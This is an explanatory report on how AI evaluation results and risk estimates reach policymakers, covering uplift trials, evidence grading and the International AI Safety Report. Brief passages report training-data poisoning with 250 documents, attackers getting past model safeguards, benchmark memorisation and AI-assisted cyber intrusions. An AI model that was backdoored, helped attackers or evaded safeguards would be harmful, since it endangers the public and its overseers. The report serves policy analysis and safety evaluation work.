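# Communicating AI evaluation results and risk estimates to policymakers

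## From a test result to a sentence a minister reads

An AI evaluation is a test of what an AI system can do, what it tends to do, or what people can make it do. Evaluators may ask a chatbot several hundred chemistry questions, or have an AI agent (a system that uses tools and works through a task on its own) try to break into a mock computer network. A risk estimate is a statement, in numbers or words, of how likely a harm is and how severe it would be. Governments now base decisions on both. The European Union's AI Act uses scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks, to help classify models by risk (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, *Validating Claims About AI*, 2025). In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order on voluntary government testing of the most advanced models, according to *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, an essay on the OECD's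 AI policy site. Most of the people who make such decisions never see the test and instead read a sentence that someone else wrote about it.

Developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI test their own models and publish the results and their safety judgements with each model in a system card. *STREAM (ChemBio)* proposes a reporting standard for these cards. Independent evaluators, such as the American think tank RAND, also test models. So do governments, and the *five-step roadmap* counts eleven jurisdictions with institutes for this purpose. The most important here are the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the United States Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI has voluntary testing agreements with Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI.

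Evidence reviewers, think-tank staff and the officials who write a minister's briefing then shorten the results, usually to the headline finding, the one or two sentences that a busy reader takes away. The readers who make the decisions are ministers, legislators, regulators and diplomats. These roles overlap, as when a developer tests its own model, writes the summary and decides whether to release the model. This is one reason why *What information should AI evaluators share?*, by Canada's AI safety institute on the website of the industry ministry ISED, asks evaluators to disclose their ties to whoever built the system.

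### Five steps from score to advice

Suppose a minister reads this: "Model K gives novices substantial help with dangerous biology, so the government should require stronger safeguards before its release." Model K and all the tests and figures about it below are invented. An institute has to go from a task result to a capability, then to an effect in the world, a risk and a recommended action to reach that sentence, and each step needs its own assumptions.

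The institute begins with 100 multiple-choice questions about laboratory work with viruses, and Model K answers 83 correctly. If the questions are a fair sample of their kind, the institute can estimate how Model K would do on similar questions. The confidence interval, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data, shows how precise that estimate is. ISED gives the 95% interval for 83 right answers in 100 as 74% to 89%, so a rival model with 87 right answers may be no better. The way scores are combined also matters. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) combined 19 public benchmarks into risk scores for 18 models. The scores fell by 14 to 37 points when they were aggregated by worst case instead of by average.

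The next claim is that Model K has a capability, for example that it "understands virology". To make this claim, the institute must assume that the questions cover the field, that the model did not see them in its training data, and that the testers used prompts and settings that brought out its real ability. Even if all of this is true, several descriptions fit the same 83 answers. *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) illustrates this with legal tests, where a high score could reflect general legal reasoning, skill at answering questions about a supplied text, or skill at spotting patterns in questions from familiar sources. These descriptions would lead to different results only on a task such as a real research memo with current authorities, so more questions of the old type may never show which one is correct.

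GPQA is a benchmark of 448 graduate-level science questions on which experts with doctorates score only 65%. Some developers cite high scores on it as evidence of scientific reasoning. Salaudeen and colleagues assess which claims these scores support, and they call their assessment subjective. In their view, the scores mostly support the claim that a model can answer graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. The claim that it can answer specialised questions across the sciences needs more evidence, for instance from medicine or engineering and from open-ended questions. The claim that it has general reasoning ability remains largely unsupported. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) gives the general rule that more abstract inferences have to meet stronger conditions.

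A capable model may still be of little use to someone who means harm. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns in an explainer for policymakers that testing a model's knowledge doesn't show how easily people could find the same information elsewhere. Evaluators therefore measure uplift, which is how much better people do a task with an AI system than with a stated baseline, such as the internet alone. The institute recruits 40 novices and divides them at random. Of the 20 with Model K, 9 complete a harmless laboratory procedure, compared with 6 of the 20 with only the internet. The uplift is 45% minus 30%, or 15 percentage points. But with groups this small, the 95% interval runs from roughly −15 to +45 points, so the trial doesn't rule out that Model K made people worse at the task.

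To apply even that result outside the study, the institute must assume that its volunteers resemble people with bad intentions and that the harmless procedure resembles the dangerous one. Such assumptions often fail. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that automated tests in controlled settings often overestimate practical usefulness. It cites an AI agent whose code worked but needed extensive work by people before a real project could use it.

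Estimating the risk also requires knowing how many people would attempt an attack and how often someone who completed this procedure would also complete all the others. Neither of the institute's tests measures these, so the institute guesses that there would be 20 attempts a year and that someone who completed this procedure would have a 1-in-100 chance of completing the rest. The expected number of successful attacks is then 20 × 0.30 × 0.01 = 0.06 a year without the model and 20 × 0.45 × 0.01 = 0.09 with it. A press officer could write that Model K raises the risk by half or that it adds three attacks a century, and both statements follow from these figures. If the true chance of completing the rest is 1 in 1,000, the model still raises the risk by half but adds only three attacks in a thousand years. These estimates also leave out how many people an attack would hurt. The *International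 AI Safety Report* (2025) acknowledges that no fully validated, systematic approach exists for assessing how severe and how likely the harms of general-purpose AI are.

The recommendation also depends on matters that no test of Model K measures, such as the burden stronger safeguards would place on legitimate biologists and how much risk a government should accept. Developers try to settle part of this in advance by setting capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which they promise stronger safeguards. Choosing those levels still requires a value judgement.

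Each step can be sound and the whole argument still fail. Reynolds writes the principle as

$$\mathrm{Warr}(C_1) \wedge \mathrm{Warr}(C_2) \not\Rightarrow \mathrm{Warr}(C_2 \circ C_1)$$

where Warr means that the evidence is good enough for the declared use. Evidence that justifies one inference and evidence that justifies the next do not, by themselves, justify running the two in sequence. The join needs support as well, because the system, the people, the conditions, the outcome or the period may differ between the studies. Say the institute put its questions to the bare Model K with safeguards switched off, whereas the novices used the public product with safeguards on. The name "Model K" covers both, and the 83% then lends no support to the 15 points. Reynolds takes a real example from law. Vendors advertised legal-research tools as free of hallucinations (fabricated or false answers)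 on the strength of how they had built them, and a preregistered evaluation later found hallucinations on more than 17% of queries.

### One study or several

The trial with 40 novices is a primary study, meaning a single experiment, test or survey that produces new data. An evidence synthesis gathers several primary studies and sets out what they show together. In a narrative review, an expert describes the literature and uses judgement to choose what to include, so a reader cannot easily tell what was left out. In a systematic review, researchers set the question, the search and the rules for inclusion in advance, then account for every study that qualifies. A meta-analysis combines the numerical results of several studies into one estimate.

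Suppose a second trial of Model K tests 200 novices, and 34 of 100 succeed with the model and 30 of 100 without it, an uplift of 4 points. A common method of meta-analysis weights each result by one over the square of its standard error (a measure of how far chance could have moved the result). The second trial, which is larger, gets about 84% of the weight, and the combined uplift is about 6 points, with an interval from −6 to +18. A minister briefed only on the first trial would have heard that the uplift was 15 points. Pooling makes sense only when the trials measured much the same thing, which is hard to arrange when developers replace their models every few months.

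Medicine also has a common language for how far to trust a body of evidence. It is called GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation), and Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of health care, has adopted it. According to *GRADE guidelines 1*, a paper accepted in 2010, reviewers start from an explicit question and specify all the important outcomes before they rate the evidence. For each outcome they rate their certainty as high, moderate, low or very low. BMJ Best Practice's *What is GRADE?* defines high certainty as a lot of confidence that the true effect is similar to the estimate, and moderate certainty as a belief that it is probably close.

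Trials begin at high and observational studies at low, as NHMRC, Australia's health research council, explains in *Assessing certainty of evidence*. Reviewers can then take off one or two levels for each of five faults:

- risk of bias, meaning flaws in how researchers designed or ran the studies
- imprecision, such as a wide confidence interval
- inconsistency between studies
- indirectness, where the people, treatments or outcomes differ from the ones in question
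- publication bias, where researchers leave unwelcome results in a drawer

They can also raise a rating, for instance when the effect is large or grows with the dose. The GRADE Working Group's *What is GRADE?* lists both among the reasons for doing so.

The evidence from the two trials of Model K would start with a grade of high. Their combined interval includes zero, and volunteers following a harmless procedure are only indirect stand-ins for attackers, so one reviewer might well lower the grade to low, while another might stop at moderate. BMJ Best Practice acknowledges that grading is subjective and that reasonable people will differ, but grading lets others see the reasons for a judgment. The strength of a recommendation is graded separately, as strong or weak, so a committee can advise action while admitting that the evidence is thin. AI evaluators have no comparable scheme in common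 use.

### What the government institutes agreed

They have begun to agree on reporting. In November 2024 governments set up an international network of testing institutes, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. They met in San Diego in December 2025, and UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists eight areas of agreement. NIST (2026), the American standards agency that houses CAISI, calls the consensus "preliminary".

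Three of the eight recommendations directly affect what a minister reads. Evaluators should describe each evaluation separately and explain how they drew out the model's abilities. They should make the main findings clear to non-specialists and keep the technical detail in the report. They should include estimates of uncertainty and explicitly justify any use of a result to support a claim about real-world effects. The members also want clear objectives, repeatable methods, test conditions that suit the purpose, quality checks, and attention to different languages and cultures.

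A sentence can report a result in plain words and still state the uncertainty, as in "In a trial of 40 novices, 9 of 20 with Model K and 6 of 20 without it completed a harmless procedure, a difference that could be due to chance." Most of the 21 people whom Emmerson and colleagues surveyed said that the dashboard's scores were easy to understand, but people can say this and still misinterpret the scores. Evaluators also can't assume that the uncertainty figures are accurate. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* warns that common analyses of benchmarks may hide assumptions, mix different notions of performance or fail to quantify uncertainty accurately.

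The network left five questions open:

- whether evaluations should use risk models, theories of how the thing they measure could lead to harm
- what evaluators should put first when money, people and time are short
- which information they should share and which they should withhold
- how flexible a report template should be
- how to test whole AI systems, with their tools and safeguards, as opposed to models alone

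Members have since begun to answer. On disclosure, ISED favours openness by default, but would withhold sensitive weapons-related material, methods for defeating safeguards, and a share of the test questions so that developers cannot train on them. UK AISI reports in *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) that INESIA, the French institute, advises evaluators with few resources to ask first which decision the work will inform, for whom, and what result would change the next step. The network's first joint guidance, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), covers only tests that software can score, and excludes uplift studies and the interpretation of results. Evaluators therefore have detailed joint advice on how to obtain the 83%, but much less on how to turn it into the minister's sentence.

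### RAND's advice, and the pull towards action

In *Policy-Oriented AI Evaluations*, a talk with slides by a RAND colleague, Ella Guest, Wei of RAND tells evaluators to ask whether showing a given capability would "activate policymaker attention and action". The capability should relate to something policymakers already care about and can act on, for example through the Biological Weapons Convention or export controls, even if it isn't the most worrying one in isolation. Wei also describes a series of evaluation methods, each more realistic and more expensive than the one before: multiple-choice questions, open-ended questions, long tasks, and uplift trials with people.

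For the write-up, Wei assumes a reader with perhaps a minute for a one-page summary. Wei advises evaluators to tie the number to a concrete risk model and to risk thresholds, so that small increases do not add up unnoticed to a large one, and then to point to a policy lever or a mitigation. The advice about risk models is sound, because an institute that publishes its guesses of 20 attempts a year and a 1-in-100 chance of finishing gives critics something to dispute. If it publishes only the 83%, readers are likely to supply their own guesses.

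The choice of what to test is a bigger problem. If evaluators pick capabilities because the results will move policymakers, a minister sees only selected results and cannot tell how they were selected. Evaluators may not test for a danger that no treaty or export rule covers. They may also never write a one-page summary of a trial that finds no uplift, because it suggests no obvious policy response. Wei also describes RAND's practice of testing many models on many benchmarks, which partly offsets this problem by giving policymakers an overview.

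Leaving out the advice does not make a report neutral, either. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that too high a standard of evidence leads governments to neglect some risks systematically. They note that calls for "evidence-based policy" helped to delay regulation of tobacco in the 1960s and of fossil fuels in the 1980s. "A difference that could be due to chance" is a fair summary of the trial with 40 novices, but a lobbyist could quote it as a reason to do nothing, even though an interval that reaches +45 points does not rule out a large effect. Policymakers must choose between acting early on weak evidence and waiting for strong evidence that may come too late (the "evidence dilemma"), and the evaluator's wording can influence that choice in either direction.

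INESIA's question about what result would change the next step is a useful check on both habits, if evaluators answer it before they run the test. For Model K, the institute would have to write down in advance how small an uplift would lead it to advise against new safeguards.

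## The International AI Safety Report: a yearly review of the whole evidence

Governments want to know what the results of AI tests show together, as well as what each one shows. The *International AI Safety Report* is the main attempt to tell them. World leaders asked for this evidence synthesis at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023. The first edition appeared in January 2025. The second appeared on 3 February 2026 and was meant to inform discussions at the AI Impact Summit in India shortly afterward.

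Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal and winner of the Turing Award, chairs the report. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) organized the second edition around three questions: what general-purpose AI can do and how that may change, what new risks it poses, and how well the available methods manage those risks. They say the report helps with the evidence dilemma. They describe what researchers know and don't know about each risk, and make no specific policy recommendations.

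### Who writes it and who checks it

A team of just over 30 people writes the text. The lead writers are Stephen Clare, an independent researcher, and Carina Prunkl of Inria, the French national computing institute. Specialists in each subject read the early drafts. A combined draft then goes to three sets of reviewers: an Expert Advisory Panel, a group of senior researchers that includes Geoffrey Hinton and Daron Acemoglu, and representatives of companies and civil society. The writers decide which comments to accept.

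According to Bengio's web page on the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 29 nations, the United Nations, the OECD and the European Union each nominated one representative to the panel. The report lists China among the countries, but not the United States, where most of the leading developers are based. Panel members give technical feedback and do not endorse any policy, and the writers have full discretion over the content.

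The overlapping roles described in the previous section also matter for judging how independent this report is. Eighteen companies reviewed the draft, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and the report assesses these companies' products and safety practices. About 30 civil society groups also reviewed it. The secretariat sits partly in UK AISI, which tests AI models itself and whose publications the report cites. None of this shows that anyone distorted the findings.

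The report's authority depends heavily on the figure of "over 100 experts". About 30 of them wrote the text, and the rest are panel members, senior advisers and other contributors. One passage in the report's introduction includes all of them in "the writing team".

### A narrative review without a confidence scale

By the definitions in the previous section, the report is a narrative review with an unusually thorough round of expert comment. Its account of its methods covers people and drafts, but gives no search terms, no rules for including or excluding studies, no count of rejected studies, and no grade for the certainty of each finding. The only stated limit on the evidence is that it appeared before December 2025. For the first edition, the writers used their own judgement to assess each source's quality, considering its originality, its influence, and how openly it discussed its methods,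 earlier work, limitations and opposing views. They did not require peer review.

The report puts an asterisk beside references that are "industry-affiliated", meaning that a for-profit AI company published them or more than half of their authors work for such a company. In practice, the asterisk also appears beside work from security firms such as CrowdStrike and Fortinet, which sell protection against the attacks they count.

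The section on cyberattacks cites 86 references for the first time, 28 of which carry an asterisk. Of the 86, 29 are preprints (papers that researchers post before a journal has reviewed them), though two of these entries lead to the same preprint under different titles. Only 15 are papers in journals or conference proceedings. Most of the others are reports and web pages from companies, governments and think tanks. A high share of preprints is normal in AI research, where a paper may describe an obsolete model by the time a journal prints it. But it means that the report's writers must rely mostly on their own judgement to assess evidence, where medicine would use peer review and formal grading.

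The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate science, provides an example of how a report of this kind could grade its findings. Under its 2010 guidance, authors rate the evidence for a finding as limited, medium or robust, depending on its type, amount, quality and consistency. They separately rate the agreement on that finding as low, medium or high. They then combine the two ratings into a confidence level on a five-step scale from very low to very high. Confidence is highest when evidence is robust and agreement is high, and lowest when evidence is limited and agreement is low. No formula covers the combinations in between, so authors must use their judgement and explain it. When they can also estimate a probability, they use terms with fixed meanings, such as "likely" for at least 66% and "very likely" for at least 90%.

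In the section on cyberattacks, the claim that AI systems can find flaws in software draws on benchmarks, competitions and real discoveries, which mostly agree. An IPCC author might give it high confidence. The claim that AI has made cyberattacks more frequent would probably get low confidence, because it draws mainly on reports by security companies, which cannot separate the effect of AI from that of better detection. The International AI Safety Report conveys this difference in ordinary prose, with phrases such as "strong evidence" and "remains uncertain". This works for someone who reads the whole section, but less well for an official who copies a single sentence into a briefing, because the sentence doesn't include the level of confidence.

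The report comes closest to a likelihood scale in a table of cyber threats. The writers judge AI "very likely" to have contributed to the rise in phishing and deepfakes, and "likely" to have contributed to influence operations. They judge its contribution to the theft of data and passwords to be limited and probably secondary to other factors. A reader used to climate reports would take "very likely" to mean at least 90%, but this report's glossary does not define the phrase.

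Government delegates approve the IPCC's summaries for policymakers line by line, in a meeting with the scientists. This is slow and can weaken the wording, but afterwards no government can easily disown the text. The AI safety report doesn't need line-by-line government approval, so its writers could publish about two months after their evidence cut-off. However, no government has committed itself to any sentence in it.

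A confidence scale would have limits here too, because AI models change from year to year, whereas climate scientists keep studying the same system. A finding about the models of 2025 could deserve high confidence and still be weak evidence about those of 2026.

### From the full section to the press release

The report's section on cyberattacks is seven pages long and opens with a box of "key information". The executive summary covers the subject in four sentences, and a press release accompanied the report. Each of these shorter versions leaves out some of the cautions in the full section.

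Bengio and colleagues warn that performance in controlled settings gives only limited insight into real attacks, because most tests measure single skills rather than a whole attack. For example, one AI system placed in the top 3% of a high-school-level hacking contest but solved none of the challenges in a professional one. Other systems issued irrelevant commands, lost track of what they had done, or could not recover from simple errors. Bengio and colleagues also warn that test scores can be too low as well as too high.

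The section qualifies its evidence on real attacks in a similar way. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that an attacker had used its models to automate 80–90% of the effort in an intrusion, with people stepping in only at critical decisions. The section attributes this figure to "one AI developer". It adds that, as of the evidence cut-off, nobody had reported a real-world attack that AI carried out entirely on its own.

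The box of key information keeps the main points. It states that nobody knows whether AI has increased the overall scale and severity of attacks, that AI cannot yet carry out attacks autonomously, and that the improvements have appeared "at least in research settings". But it omits the failure in the professional contest. It also mentions the semi-autonomous intrusion without naming the source, so readers can't tell that the only account came from the company whose model the attacker used.

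The executive summary's four sentences on cyberattacks keep only one uncertainty, whether attackers or defenders will benefit more. They omit that the effect on the number of attacks is unknown and that human attackers are still needed. They state without attribution that criminals and state-associated attackers are "actively using" AI, whereas the section bases the point about states on analyses by AI developers. A page of key developments a few pages earlier keeps that attribution. The executive summary has no references, and so no asterisks. Its later paragraphs warn that tests before release do not reliably predict real-world risk, but a reader who turns straight to cyberattacks would miss this.

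The press release, *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), leaves out even the question of who benefits more. In it, the Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report tells journalists that criminals use AI in cyberattacks, that AI can write harmful code and find flaws, and that an AI agent did very well in a competition.

That competition is the most quotable item in all four versions, and it changes the most on the way:

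| Version | Who achieved the result | What they found | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full section | "One AI system", in a contest where systems had conventional security tools | 77% of the vulnerabilities that the organisers introduced, and some unintentional ones | None given |
| Key information | An AI agent | 77% of vulnerabilities "in real software" | Top 5% of over 400 mostly human teams |
| Executive summary | An AI agent | 77% of the vulnerabilities "present in real software" | None given |
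| Press release | An AI agent | No figure | Top 5% of teams |

The contest was the AI Cyber Challenge, which DARPA, the research agency of the American defence department, ran over two years. The full section cites DARPA's own announcement, *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). In the final, seven teams each used an automated system to search real code for flaws that the organisers had planted. Together, the systems found 54 of the 70 planted flaws that DARPA originally counted, or 77%. The trade news site Cybersecurity Dive reported the figure as the finalists' joint result.

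So the 77% is almost certainly the combined result of seven systems, although even the full section attributes it to "one AI system". The figure is also out of date, because DARPA later recounted the planted flaws and found 63, which raises the share to 86%. The rank seems to come from somewhere else. No one in this contest can have beaten hundreds of mostly human teams, because only 42 teams took part in the semifinals, according to Cybersecurity Dive, and all the finalists were automated systems. The writers or editors may have merged this contest's result with one from another hacking contest.

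The shorter versions also distort the result by omitting that the organisers had planted the flaws. The organisers could calculate the percentage found only because they knew how many they had planted. Nobody can calculate the share of flaws found "in real software", because nobody knows how many flaws real software contains. The finalists also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted, but there is no known total to compare these with.

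The executive summary also omits the contest's purpose. DARPA wanted tools for defenders, and the scoring rewarded teams for repairing flaws quickly. The systems patched 43 of the 54 planted flaws they found, at an average cost of about $152 per task. The summary lists the 77% figure under malicious use and doesn't mention these repairs. An accurate version would not be much longer: "In a contest to build defensive tools, seven AI systems together found 54 of 63 planted flaws and repaired 43."

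Correcting these mistakes raises the published share but probably lowers the result for any single system. The broad claim that AI is good at finding flaws holds either way, but the episode reveals a weakness in the method. More than 100 experts contributed to the report and several groups read the draft, yet the wrong number stayed in. Expert reviewers are good at spotting a wrong judgement, but few of them will open a cited web page to check a percentage. In a Cochrane review, two people normally extract the key numbers from each study independently and then compare them. A narrative review has no such routine unless its editors add one, but an executive summary has few enough figures for someone to check them all.

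Even careful sources can mix up denominators. DARPA writes in one place that the teams patched 68% of the vulnerabilities they identified, but 68% is the share of all 63 planted flaws. The teams identified 54 of those flaws and patched 43, which is about 80% of the ones they identified.

### Updates between the yearly editions

In October 2025, nine months after the first edition, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) published a shorter report, *International AI Safety Report 2025: First Key Update*. Bengio explained in the foreword that AI changes significantly within months, and sometimes weeks, which is too fast for one publication a year.

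The update covered AI capabilities and their implications for several risks. It reported developments that were not in the January edition, which supports Bengio's point. In late 2024, the best AI systems solved about 40% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software-engineering problems. By the time of the update, they solved over 60%. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions written by experts, models from early 2024 answered less than 5% correctly, and by August 2025 the best model answered about 26% correctly. Several developers had also released their newest models with stronger safeguards against misuse for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

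The *Second Key Update*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), followed in November and covered safeguards and risk management. It reported that the number of companies with a published framework for managing the risks of their most advanced models had more than doubled during the year, to at least 12. It also reported that an attacker who slips as few as 250 malicious documents into a model's training data can make the model misbehave in response to particular prompts. Smaller teams wrote the two updates, with 18 people on the first and 13 on the second.

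Each update opens with a page of highlights, and some cautions are missing there too. The October highlights give the score of over 60% on SWE-bench Verified and rightly add that success on realistic workplace tasks remains low, but evidence that models had memorised some of the benchmark appears only in the body of the update. One analysis found that their output overlapped word for word with the benchmark's problems by up to 35%, compared with 18% for similar tasks from other benchmarks. The November highlights state that "tests show" sophisticated attackers can get past safeguards about half the time when given ten attempts, while the body makes clear that AI developers reported these success rates themselves.

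The February press release also seems to have dropped a caution from the October update. The Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report announced that AI systems could complete some software tasks that would take a programmer "multiple hours", but did not include a success rate. In the October update, Bengio and colleagues had put the figure at just over two hours for tasks on which the systems succeed half the time. The February report's page of key developments gives about half an hour for tasks that AI agents complete "reliably".

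A quick update also changes the kind of evidence that governments receive. Other researchers have had little time to replicate or criticize new results, so an update that concentrates on them is more a collection of individual studies than a synthesis of settled literature. The finding about 250 documents, for example, rests on a single cited study. The update partly makes up for this by repeating how uncertain the real-world effects are.

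No third update seems to have appeared by October 2026. If so, governments have received nothing from this series about evidence published since the end of November 2025, a longer gap than the one that led Bengio to start the updates.

### The United Nations panel

Governments got a second international assessment on 1 July 2026, when the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its *Preliminary Report*, five days before the first United Nations Global Dialogue on AI Governance opened in Geneva. According to a Reuters report in The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, the panel has 40 members from every region, who serve three-year terms and are independent of any government, institution or company.

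The UN panel has a much broader scope than the AI safety report. Its seven domains cover health, education, agriculture, the economy, the environment, human rights, democracy and child safety, and it assesses opportunities as well as risks. The first edition of the safety report also covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects. For the second, Bengio and the writers narrowed the scope to risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, partly to avoid duplicating the panel's work.

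The panel issues its findings in its own name, whereas the government nominees on the safety report only advise the writers. The panel plans to publish an annual report, hold consultations and write short briefs on fast-moving issues. The next annual report is due for a second Global Dialogue in New York in May 2027. In September 2026 the panel published a report on an intrusion by AI agents at the company Hugging Face, which a later section covers.

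Both the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the safety report start from the evidence dilemma, but the panel words its conclusions more firmly. Its central warning is that current safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities. The safety report, as quoted in Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published* (2026), says it is "unclear" whether current safeguards will work well enough for more capable systems.

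The two documents are not fully independent, because Bengio chairs one and co-chairs the other, and both must draw on much the same small body of research. A diplomat who receives both might mistake their broad agreement for independent confirmation. The panel's main contribution is political. Its United Nations mandate and members from every region may give its findings more weight with governments that had no part in the Bletchley process.

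### How the evidence could improve

In July 2025 a group of 20 AI researchers and policy scholars argued that AI still lacks mature methods for certifying evidence (deciding whether a given study is credible) and synthesising it. Health policy already has such methods, and they gave GRADE as an example. They thought the AI safety report was well placed to do both, though at least five of them worked on its 2026 edition as writers or senior advisers.

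The group mostly proposed ways to produce better evidence:

- Governments should encourage testing before release. Outside testers should disclose how much time and access they had, whether the developer paid them, and whether they were free to publish unfavourable results.
- Large developers should have to publish more about their safety practices, for the public as well as for governments.
- Governments should monitor harm after release, for instance with incident reporting like that in American cybersecurity law.
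- Researchers who break a company's terms of service to test its models in good faith should have legal protection.
- Policy should favour defences that already have good evidence behind them, such as more secure software, which would help with or without AI.
- Governments should help the divided camps of AI researchers to work out where they agree.

They also suggested that governments decide in advance which evidence would lead to which response, as some already do in fiscal and disaster policy. People who disagree about when a danger will appear may still agree on what to do if it does.

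Several of these proposals would fill gaps in the section on cyberattacks. If companies had to report attacks to a common database, researchers would be better able to tell a real increase in attacks from better detection. Outsiders could check claims, such as the claim that 80–90% of one intrusion was automated, if developers had to publish more of what they know about misuse. But none of the proposals would introduce a scheme for grading confidence, so ministers would still read findings with no stated level of confidence, even if the evidence improved.

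Some of the report's weaknesses come from its aim of reviewing all the evidence. It covers so many subjects that none gets much space, and it has cited 527 references by the end of the section on cyberattacks, less than halfway through the text. Bengio and colleagues narrowed the scope of the second edition in response to this breadth, but the report still ranges from labour markets to loss of control over AI systems.

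Writing for many contributors also affects the wording. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that contributors differ on some points, and they often present opposing views side by side, attributing them to "some experts" or "other researchers". This is fair to both sides, but a reader cannot tell whether the experts are evenly split or one person disagrees with fifty. An IPCC-style rating of agreement would at least separate those cases. Bengio and colleagues respond to the wider charge of vagueness by saying that the evidence itself is thin, and they list the gaps in each section on a risk. In a passage that Computer Weekly quoted, they wrote that such gaps "define the limits of what any current assessment can confidently claim".

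Reliance on company documents is harder to avoid, because developers can see how people misuse their models and outsiders mostly cannot. A review that excluded company sources would have little to report on real attacks, and its summary of biological risks would lose its most striking result, which comes from a developer's own system card. But companies have reasons to publish some findings and withhold others, and a security firm gains customers when a threat looks serious. The asterisks disclose company sources to readers who reach the references. For everyone else, the executive summary could add "according to AI companies" where it applies.

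## Biological uplift studies: single experiments and what they add up to

Governments want to know whether AI makes it easier to build a biological weapon, but nobody can test that directly. Researchers instead run uplift trials, like the invented trial of Model K, usually with the internet as the baseline. Few real trials are public. Each came out under its own headline, so a minister's view of the danger could depend on which trial the briefing included.

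### Two trials in early 2024

In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) of RAND ran a red-team exercise, in which participants play the attackers. Thirty-six people worked in teams to plan a biological attack on paper. Some teams had only the internet, and others also had one of two AI models. Experts then scored each plan's viability on a nine-point scale. According to a summary by AI CERTs, a certification company, plans made with a model scored 0.22 points lower on average than those made with the internet alone, with a p-value of 0.64. This means that if the models made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 64% of the time. Plans made with one model scored 0.12 points higher than the internet-only plans, and plans made with the other scored 0.56 points lower.

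Because people worked in teams, there were far fewer plans to compare than participants, and one able biologist could raise a team's score. Mouton and colleagues acknowledged that their method is sensitive to who is on each team. The highest-scoring team concentrated on getting around a model's safeguards.

RAND told policymakers in its abstract that the models of the day "did not measurably change the risk" of an attack. The exercise measured the quality of written plans, which is only one part of the risk, and only the word "measurably" conveyed the statistical uncertainty. An Effective Altruism Forum post linking to the study soon left that word out of its title, *RAND report finds no effect of current LLMs*, although the post did quote the caveat about team membership. According to DailyAI, Mouton himself said that the result did not rule out future models helping attackers.

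OpenAI published a larger trial, *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), in the same month. It tested 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 people who had taken at least one university biology course. Half of each group had the internet, and the other half also had GPT-4. Participants had up to five hours to complete five written research tasks, and graders scored their answers without knowing who had used GPT-4. Participants with GPT-4 scored higher on a ten-point accuracy scale, by 0.88 points among the experts and 0.25 among the students, but neither difference was statistically significant.

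The two gains are not directly comparable because OpenAI gave the experts a research version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions, while the students had a version with the usual refusals. The experts may have gained more because they knew more biology or because their model refused less, and the trial cannot separate these two effects.

OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 provides "at most a mild uplift". With about 25 people in each arm of each group, the trial could detect only very large effects, as OpenAI acknowledged. A trial of that size can provide evidence against a very large effect, but it can't establish that the effect is at most mild. OpenAI also counted how many people scored at least 8 out of 10, its threshold for concern. More people did so with GPT-4 on almost every task, but these differences were also not statistically significant. OpenAI warned against relying on statistical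 significance alone and called for research on how large an effect would matter. The Independent ran a headline claiming that OpenAI "says it probably won't happen", though OpenAI had given no probability of an attack. The story itself correctly called the finding inconclusive.

### Two stronger claims in 2025

Anthropic's trial of its Claude 4 models suggested the opposite. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet resources, and the others also had Claude with its safeguards removed. Anthropic recruited the participants through two contractors, and the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans with a detailed rubric. Anthropic says it used the internet as the baseline because it is the most accessible alternative to an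 AI model.

Anthropic wrote, in a passage reproduced on the website AI for Less Suffering, that participants with Claude 4 models received "much higher scores" and made substantially fewer critical failures than the control group. A large effect can show up even in groups this small, but its size is very uncertain. If individual scores on a 100-point rubric had a standard deviation of 20 points, the 95% interval for the difference in mean score between two groups of nine would extend about 20 points in either direction.

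Anthropic tested its own product in this trial, but the result was inconvenient for the company, since it contributed to the decision to release Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards. The Future of Life Institute listed no comparable trial for six other developers, including OpenAI. The list evidently leaves out older work, because OpenAI's 2024 trial is missing.

The most quoted figure of that year came from the Virology Capabilities Test, which compared AI models with experts working without them. OpenAI's model o3 outscored 94% of the expert virologists who took the test. The questions ask how to solve practical problems in virus laboratories, and each requires picking out all the correct statements from a set. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use any resource except AI models and colleagues.

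The 94% figure means that o3 scored higher than 94% of the experts, not that it answered 94% of the questions correctly. A model can beat most experts on a hard test while still getting many answers wrong. The result is good evidence that o3 has knowledge that experts use, but it does not show whether a novice could ask o3 the right questions, recognise a bad answer and then carry out the work by hand. The next large trial tested this with o3 among the models.

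### Four people against five

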